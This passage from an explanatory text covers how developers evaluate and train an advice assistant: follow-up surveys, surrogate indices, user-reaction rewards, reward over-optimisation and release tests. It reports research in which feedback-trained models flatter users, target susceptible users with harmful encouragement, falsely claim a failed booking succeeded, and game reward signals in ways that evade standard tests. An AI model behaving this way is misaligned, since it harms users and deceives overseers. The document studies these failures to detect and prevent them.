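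Together, the trials also suggest that a general well-being scale is not sensitive enough to judge advice, because too much else affects well-being over three weeks. Questions closely tied to the decision, such as whether the user knows how long his savings will last, are more likely to show a difference.

### Linking later ratings to what people did

Asking everyone on a fixed date wastes many of the questions, because some users will have acted within a day and others won't have decided yet. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking when something relevant seems to have happened. Its browser extension, BITE, detects conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics, including jobs, travel and relationships, and asks for a rating straight away. It then checks the user's Gmail account for a related email. If a user has asked about a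 trip and a hotel confirmation arrives, the extension shows them the old conversation and asks whether it influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently.

Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected second ratings for 71 of them, an average of 44 hours after the first. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them pointed out that the policy no longer existed.

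The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the researchers tested five qualities. If none had changed and the tests were independent, at least one would appear this significant by chance about 21% of the time. Ratings from the same person also aren't independent, and 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues present the numbers as exploratory and say they can't tell whether people judged better the second time, had different expectations or were influenced by hindsight. The study shows that the procedure works for willing participants, but it doesn't establish how often advice disappoints.

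The loss of privacy is large. To find related events, the software has to read the user's conversations and emails, and the people who wrote to him never agreed to that. It also records which sites he visits, when he visits them, and the page titles. If he is thinking of resigning, those records could include the sites of a debt adviser, a divorce lawyer and his employer's competitors.

BITE limits the exposure by keeping the browsing record on the user's device. When it asks for a second rating, it shows him the period between the conversation and the email, and he decides whether to share the relevant sites from that period and no others. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, for example over individual pages. It would be safer for the advice team to ask a direct question, such as "Did you check this advice anywhere else?", even though memory is less reliable than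 a log.

Email is also a poor guide to decisions whose consequences take a long time to appear. The extension asks again only if the number of distinct words the two texts share is at least half the number of distinct words across both. Two texts with 100 distinct words each must therefore share at least 67. A hotel confirmation might meet this threshold, but no email reliably shows that someone regrets leaving his job.

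### What a follow-up survey costs

Suppose the team has an encouraging version of the assistant and a cautious one, gives each to randomly chosen users, and asks them a month later whether they are glad they followed the advice. To detect a difference $d$ between the versions, it needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

replies per version, where $p$ is the share of users who are glad. The figure 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $p$ near one half and a difference of five percentage points, $n$ is about 1,570. If the team asks 5% of users, so as not to pester everyone, and 40% of those reply, only one conversation in 50 yields an answer.

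| Difference to detect | Replies per version | Conversations per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 20,000 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 78,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 490,000 |

A company with millions of users can find 78,000 such conversations quickly, but a small one may need a year. The small company could recruit a paid panel instead. If 95% of participants came back, as in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, it would need about 1,650 people per version. At an assumed $10 each, two versions would cost $33,000, more than a third of what the team plans to spend on ratings. Nearly all panel members would answer, while most real users won't, but panel members may not have a decision to make as real users do.

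Nonresponse distorts the results more than the small sample does. If the cautious version is better by five points, but people disappointed by the encouraging version are especially likely to abandon the product and ignore the survey, the results can understate the cautious version's advantage.

| | Encouraging version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are glad | 50% | 55% |
| Reply rate among glad users | 50% | 50% |
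| Reply rate among disappointed users | 20% | 30% |
| Overall reply rate | 35% | 41% |
| Glad users among those who reply | 71% | 67% |

The wrong version now leads by four points in the survey, and surveying more people in the same way wouldn't correct the error. The difference in overall reply rates is a warning, but equal rates wouldn't prove that the same kinds of people had replied. The team should pick a few hundred non-repliers at random from each version and offer them a larger payment or a phone call. If those who then answer are less glad than the people who replied at once, the team can weight their answers to represent everyone who didn't reply at first.

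Asking people whether they are glad they followed the advice creates a further problem, because only those who followed it can say yes. If the cautious version persuades half its users and the encouraging version persuades nearly all of them, the two groups of followers are different kinds of people, and comparing their answers is unfair even if users were randomly assigned to a version. Everyone should therefore get a question they can answer whether or not they followed the advice, such as "Are you happy with what you decided?"

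Users' late answers can also train a reward model, but it learns slowly from them. Suppose two users get different answers from the assistant, and the one who got the better answer ends up happier 60% of the time. By the earlier rule for the value of a label, that outcome is worth one ninth as much as a label from a rater who is right 80% of the time. But where most raters share a bias towards the worse answer, even a noisy outcome is worth more than their labels. The team should therefore concentrate its follow-up on resignations, quarrels and repeated reassurance.

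### Predicting the late outcome from early signs

A month is still too soon to know whether a business will last, and by the time the team knows, it will probably have replaced the assistant that gave the advice. Economists face the same delay when they evaluate job training. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early results into a prediction of a later one. The researchers applied the method to a job-training experiment in California and found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

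The team starts with past users whose late outcome it knows. Let $Y$ be that outcome, $S$ the early signs and $X$ what the team knew about each user beforehand. It estimates the average outcome for every combination of signs and background:

$$h(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. The team then runs a new experiment, observes only the early signs, and compares the average index between versions:

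$$\text{estimated effect} = E[\,h(S,X) \mid \text{cautious}\,] - E[\,h(S,X) \mid \text{encouraging}\,]$$

Suppose the early sign is whether the user has worked out, within a week, how many months his savings would last. Among past users who had, 70% were glad of their decision six months later, compared with 45% of the others. In the new experiment, 50% of users work this out within a week with the cautious version and 30% with the encouraging one. The index is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 45% = 57.5% for the cautious version and 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 45% = 52.5% for the encouraging one.

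The estimated benefit is five points, a difference that took 1,570 survey replies to detect. Detecting the 20-point difference in the early sign takes about 90 replies per version, which the team has within a week. The smaller sample is enough only if the team already has an accurate estimate of the 25-point gap between past users.

The estimate is right only under three conditions:

- The team assigns versions at random, or can adjust for every relevant difference between the groups.
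- The version affects the late outcome only through the early signs. This fails if the encouraging version also persuades people to borrow money and no sign records the loan.
- The signs predict the outcome as well for new users as they did for past ones. A recession could break this link, because people who did the sum might fail anyway.

Using several signs makes the second condition more plausible. The team could also check whether the user has found a paying customer, arranged insurance and discussed the plan with his family. Athey and colleagues derive limits on how wrong the estimate can be when the condition fails, and suggest testing the condition on other outcomes that are already known.

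The conditions become much harder to meet once the team trains the assistant to produce the early sign. The assistant may learn to ask for two numbers at the start of every conversation and do the calculation itself. Now 90% of users know how long their savings would last, and the index rises ten points to 67.5%. But past users who did the calculation may have fared better only because they were careful people. If so, the 40% of users who know the answer only because the assistant gave it to them gain nothing from it, and the true share who are glad stays at 57.5%.

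Anderson and colleagues describe the general difficulty as credit assignment, or working out which of many earlier answers deserves credit for a late result. Late results are rare and noisy, so training follows whatever signal is plentiful. Early signs are plentiful for the same reason they appeal to the team.

The index is therefore safer for choosing between versions than for training them, provided the team trained those versions on something else. But repeatedly picking the highest-scoring of dozens of candidates also weakens the link between the signs and the benefit, since some candidates will score well by producing a sign without the benefit. After each release, the team should follow a random sample of users for the full six months and compare their answers with the prediction. If users who did the sum are no longer gladder than other users, the team should drop that sign from the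 index.

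## Adding users' reactions and testing before release

Follow-up surveys take months, but developers can collect users' reactions to an assistant's answers every day at almost no cost. They use these reactions to train assistants and to decide whether a new version is ready for release.

### What users' reactions measure

| Signal | Who gives it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or heart | The few users who bother to click | Whether an answer pleased or annoyed them at once |
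| Choice between two answers side by side | Users who agree to pick one | Which answer they like better on first reading |
| Continued use, or retention | Everyone | Whether they come back, for whatever reason |

An A/B test compares these signals between versions by giving randomly chosen users the new version and the rest the old one. Because the users are chosen at random, any difference beyond chance comes from the version rather than from the kind of people using it. But the test can only compare what the signals measure, so if users enjoy flattery, an A/B test of thumbs ratings will correctly show that they prefer the flattering version.

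Users know their own circumstances, which raters can only guess. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), all at Meta, argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. Users also leave a huge number of reactions, though these come from a small minority. Users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, if 10,000 people received advice about quitting their jobs, about ten would leave a heart, and they would hardly be typical of the group.

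But users also judge answers to their own requests. A post on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, argues that this probably leads to sycophancy, as votes on Chatbot Arena suggested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of user reactions contributing to a bad release. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025, and in more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

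OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs signal probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much, because neither account gives the weights or reports an experiment that removed one change at a time.

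OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What OpenAI saw | What the check missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of requests | Generally good results | No test for release tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style |
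| Safety tests | The model had to pass these before release | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The signals didn't show sycophancy in enough detail |

OpenAI went with the favourable numbers despite the experts' unease, and later wrote that this was the wrong call. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

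OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. Its most important promise was to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025, it reported that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and they don't establish that later models gave better advice.

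### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues give the numbers that OpenAI's accounts lack. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would receive a heart reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each and varying the weight on predicted hearts. They compared the versions in an A/B test on Meta's assistant, with at least a million user messages per version.

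| Result | Weight 0 on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of messages with a heart | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 9.7% gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one user may send many.

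Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but a reward model's scale has no true zero, so percentages of its score mean little. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.25 means raters would prefer the original version's answer to the most heart-seeking version's about 56% of the time. The average loss is modest, though it could be larger on some kinds of request.

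The trained versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but the length of their answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, so the model learned to end conversations.

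Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. That could hurt the user who asks about quitting his job, because answer B is valuable for asking about his savings. But the researchers counted questions at the end of a message, such as offers of further help, so the trained versions may not ask fewer questions about a user's finances.

There is still a reasonable case for using hearts. Among Meta's users, a ten-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would make it about 32%. The heart model's scores also correlated at 0.95 with actual changes in hearts across ten earlier versions, so Meta could use it to predict before release whether users would like a version less. However, the link between hearts and staying is only a correlation,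 and retention also counts people who return every evening for reassurance. The heart model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues recommend using its score for release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

### Assistants that single out susceptible users

Average results can hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the simulated user told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a personal problem, such as the temptation to take drugs. "Gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded sound advice.

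Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while it still advised the others properly. The result held when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible. The model learns to use whatever clues separate people who reward bad advice from people who don't. In the running example, the assistant might encourage a lonely user to resign at once but ask about savings if the user writes like an accountant.

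In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. It learned to claim the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot. Adding general safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the training set.

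Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer relying on the scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made some users reward harm, so we can't tell from the results how often real users would. The models were also small, with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Still, the 2% result is a good reason not to rely on averages. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

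### Mixing signals can reverse a choice

Most developers combine reward signals by giving each a weight and adding them up. Suppose the primary reward, based on careful raters, puts answer B ahead by 1.0, and users' reactions put answer A ahead by 1.5. If reactions carry a share $w$ of the total weight, B's lead is

$$(1-w) \times 1.0 - w \times 1.5 = 1 - 2.5w$$

The lead disappears at $w = 0.4$, and beyond that point A wins.

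| Weight on users' reactions | B's combined lead | Odds after training ($\tau$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 7.4 to 1 for B |
| 20% | 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 for B |
| 40% | 0 | Even |
| 60% | −0.5 | 2.7 to 1 for A |

A and B are already equally likely at 40%, even though the primary reward has most of the weight. At 20%, B is still more likely, but the assistant gives reckless advice much more often than before. A release test that checks only which answer is more common would miss that increase.

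The effect of each weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If the team switched to a reaction model whose scores were twice as spread out, A's lead on that signal would be 3.0 and the choice would flip at a weight of 25%. The team should therefore rescale the signals before mixing them, so that typical differences between answers are about the same size on each.

Several changes that are harmless individually can add up in the same way. If B leads by 1 and each of three updates moves the combined score towards A by 0.4, any one of them leaves B ahead by 0.6, but all three put A ahead by 0.2. OpenAI's explanation of the April update describes this kind of accumulation. Because of this risk, a developer has to test the final combination even after testing each part.

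### Limits that other signals can't override

With a weighted sum, enough hearts can make up for any loss in quality. The developer can prevent this with a limit, setting a minimum for one signal and using the others only to choose among answers that meet it. For example, if no answer may score more than 0.5 below the best candidate on the primary reward, A is excluded however many hearts it gets, because it scores 1.0 below B. Han and colleagues suggest a limit of this kind, which would reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they didn't test it.

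*Safe RLHF* (2023) shows how to build a limit on harm into training. It uses one model to score reward and another to score harm, which it calls cost, then subtracts the harm score times a penalty weight from the reward. The weight rises while the assistant exceeds the permitted harm and falls once it complies. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports the same rise and fall in an experiment that trained directly on comparisons. When the researchers loosened the limit, helpfulness improved and harmlessness got worse, so someone still has to decide where to set it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) covers several minimum requirements at once.

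Such limits usually apply to an average, which can hide bad answers to the users who need protection. Suppose 95% of answers exceed the minimum by 0.2 and 5% fall short of it by 3. The average is 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 3, or 0.04 above the minimum, so the assistant passes. The team should therefore set separate limits for requests about quitting, quarrels and reassurance, and check individual answers where it can.

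A limit also has the faults of the signal it is based on. If A charmed the raters who supplied the comparisons, the primary reward will rank A first and the limit will exclude B. Weighted sums are still useful when the signals measure things that people may reasonably trade against each other, such as warmth and brevity, but a limit is better for invented facts and missing warnings.

### Training too hard on a reward model

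Even a single reward model becomes misleading if training pushes too far. Its score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then used the smaller models to select answers or to train the model that wrote them, and checked the results with the gold model.

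They measured how far the assistant had moved with $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the new and old probabilities of each answer. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model starts to mislead. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. At $d = 4$, the whole gain is gone. With reinforcement learning the curve has a slightly different shape, $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, but it also rises and then falls.

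More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance, though these were models from 2022. A penalty for drifting from the starting version worked like stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that version.

In later work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Their tests used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 12%, since $\sqrt{11.5/9.2}$ is 1.12. If the team permits much more divergence than its data support,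 it gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

Other remedies have also proved partial:

- Retraining the reward model on the assistant's new answers reduces the problem, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the improvement levels off after about three rounds.
- Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods like DPO, and correcting for length didn't cure it.
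- *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model as the assistant changes. It describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, which the assistant exploited until training collapsed.

The "true" score in every gold-model experiment comes from a stand-in for raters. That score would include any bias real raters share, so it could keep rising even as the advice harmed users.

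A developer can at least look for the reward score beyond which real quality declines. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method by Moskovitz and colleagues that first trains without a drift penalty to find that score, then trains the assistant only up to it. The advice team has no gold model, but it can save a copy of the assistant at regular intervals and have new raters compare the copies. When the raters stop preferring the later copy, training should stop, whatever the reward model's score.

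### What recommender systems have already shown

Social networks and video sites faced the same problem years earlier, because what people click on often differs from what they say they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this difference can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. The paper compares such a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps, although the guest wishes someone would take it away.

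In their model, each person has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. The thoughtful side wants to see a certain number of items, such as videos, and then leave. But whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, the person moves on to the next one without thinking. Suppose each wanted item is worth 0.5 more than whatever else the person would be doing, and each unwanted one wastes time worth 1.

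| Content | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More valuable | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2.0 |
| More tempting | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |

The chance that an item tempts the impulsive side is one half in the first two rows and two thirds in the last. An A/B test would show the same increase in session length for both changes, although one helps users and the other harms them. If the chance rose to three quarters, people would watch three unwanted items per visit and lose 0.5 overall. The thoughtful side would then decide not to visit, so engagement would climb steadily and then collapse.

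Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence from a workshop with people from seven large platforms. They report that tests for launching a feature typically run for one or two weeks, which in some cases was too short to show even whether a change would raise or lower use. When Facebook removed some of its measures against low-quality content for a random group of users, their activity was up by about 0.4% after a month but down after two years. YouTube showed fewer tabloid-style videos, and watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks but overtook the comparison group's within three months.

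These platforms measured activity rather than benefit, so longer tests brought them closer to what users want, but not all the way. Asking users directly also has limits, because ranking changes seldom moved general satisfaction enough to detect and typically affected well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Narrow questions, such as whether a user had received unwanted contact, worked better. Cunningham and colleagues' examples may understate the problem for assistants, because an assistant can write whatever earns a reaction, while a feed can only select from existing items.

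### A release test for the advice assistant

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends judging the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial requests and safety tests, because a high reward score isn't enough. The advice team can run its checks in order of risk, so that no user is given a version that has failed an earlier check. Before it sees any results, the team should write down what would block the launch, because OpenAI had to weigh its testers' doubts when it already had favourable numbers.

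1. **Held-out raters.** People who supplied no training data compare the new version with the current one on 400 fresh requests. Experts judge those with costly omissions or hidden errors. The new version must win at least half of the comparisons. A version that would win 55% in the long run passes this test about 98% of the time, and one that would win 45% passes about 2% of the time.
2. **Sycophancy tests.** The team takes 200 real requests of the kind used in training and writes each in three forms with identical facts. In one the user sounds neutral, in another he clearly hopes for a yes, and in the last he sounds lonely and dependent on the assistant. Raters count how often the advice becomes riskier than in the neutral form.
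3. **Hands-on testing.** People who know how the assistant should behave talk to it for several days, including long conversations in which they push back.
4. **A small release with delayed follow-up.** A random group of users gets the new version, and the team asks them and a comparison group a month later whether they are happy with what they decided. This takes about 1,570 replies per version, with the extra effort to reach non-repliers described earlier.

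The matched requests in the second step can reveal targeting that an average would hide. Suppose 2% of users sound dependent, and the assistant gives reckless advice to 80% of them and to nobody else. In a random sample of 200 conversations, only about three would show the problem, and reviewers could easily dismiss them as ordinary mistakes. The problem would appear in about 160 of the 200 dependent-sounding requests.

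| Step | Result that blocks the launch |
|---|---|
| Held-out raters | The new version wins fewer than half of the comparisons, or experts find more serious errors or omissions than before |
| Sycophancy tests | Advice shifts towards the user's hopes clearly more often than in the current version, or dependent-sounding users get riskier advice than others |
| Hands-on testing | Testers report a problem that nobody can explain or rule out |
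| Small release | The share of users happy with their decision is more than 1.5 points lower than in the comparison group |

With 200 requests, a rise from 10% to 18% in shifted advice is just large enough to distinguish from chance. The margin of error in the last step is about 3.5 points, so a version that trails by more than 1.5 points could plausibly be more than five points worse. An equally good version would still fail this step about one time in five, and the team could then extend the follow-up instead of abandoning it.

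A jump in thumbs-down clicks or a drop in retention should stop the release until somebody has found the cause, but a rise in thumbs-up clicks or retention shouldn't make up for a failure in another check. Under this rule, the favourable A/B result couldn't have outweighed the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The sycophancy tests would probably have caught the model's flattery earlier, but held-out raters might have liked it as much as users did.

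A month's wait for every update is short enough to fit between major updates at OpenAI's pace. The company had made five to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. Urgent safety fixes can skip the wait. After the full release, the team should keep a small random group on the old version for six months, since the effects at Facebook and YouTube changed direction after the first few weeks.

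If a version fails, the team should write new requests before testing the next one. Otherwise the developers will gradually fit the assistant to the test. A version can also pass by luck. If the team tries ten versions that would each win only 45% of comparisons, there is about a 20% chance that at least one passes the first step.
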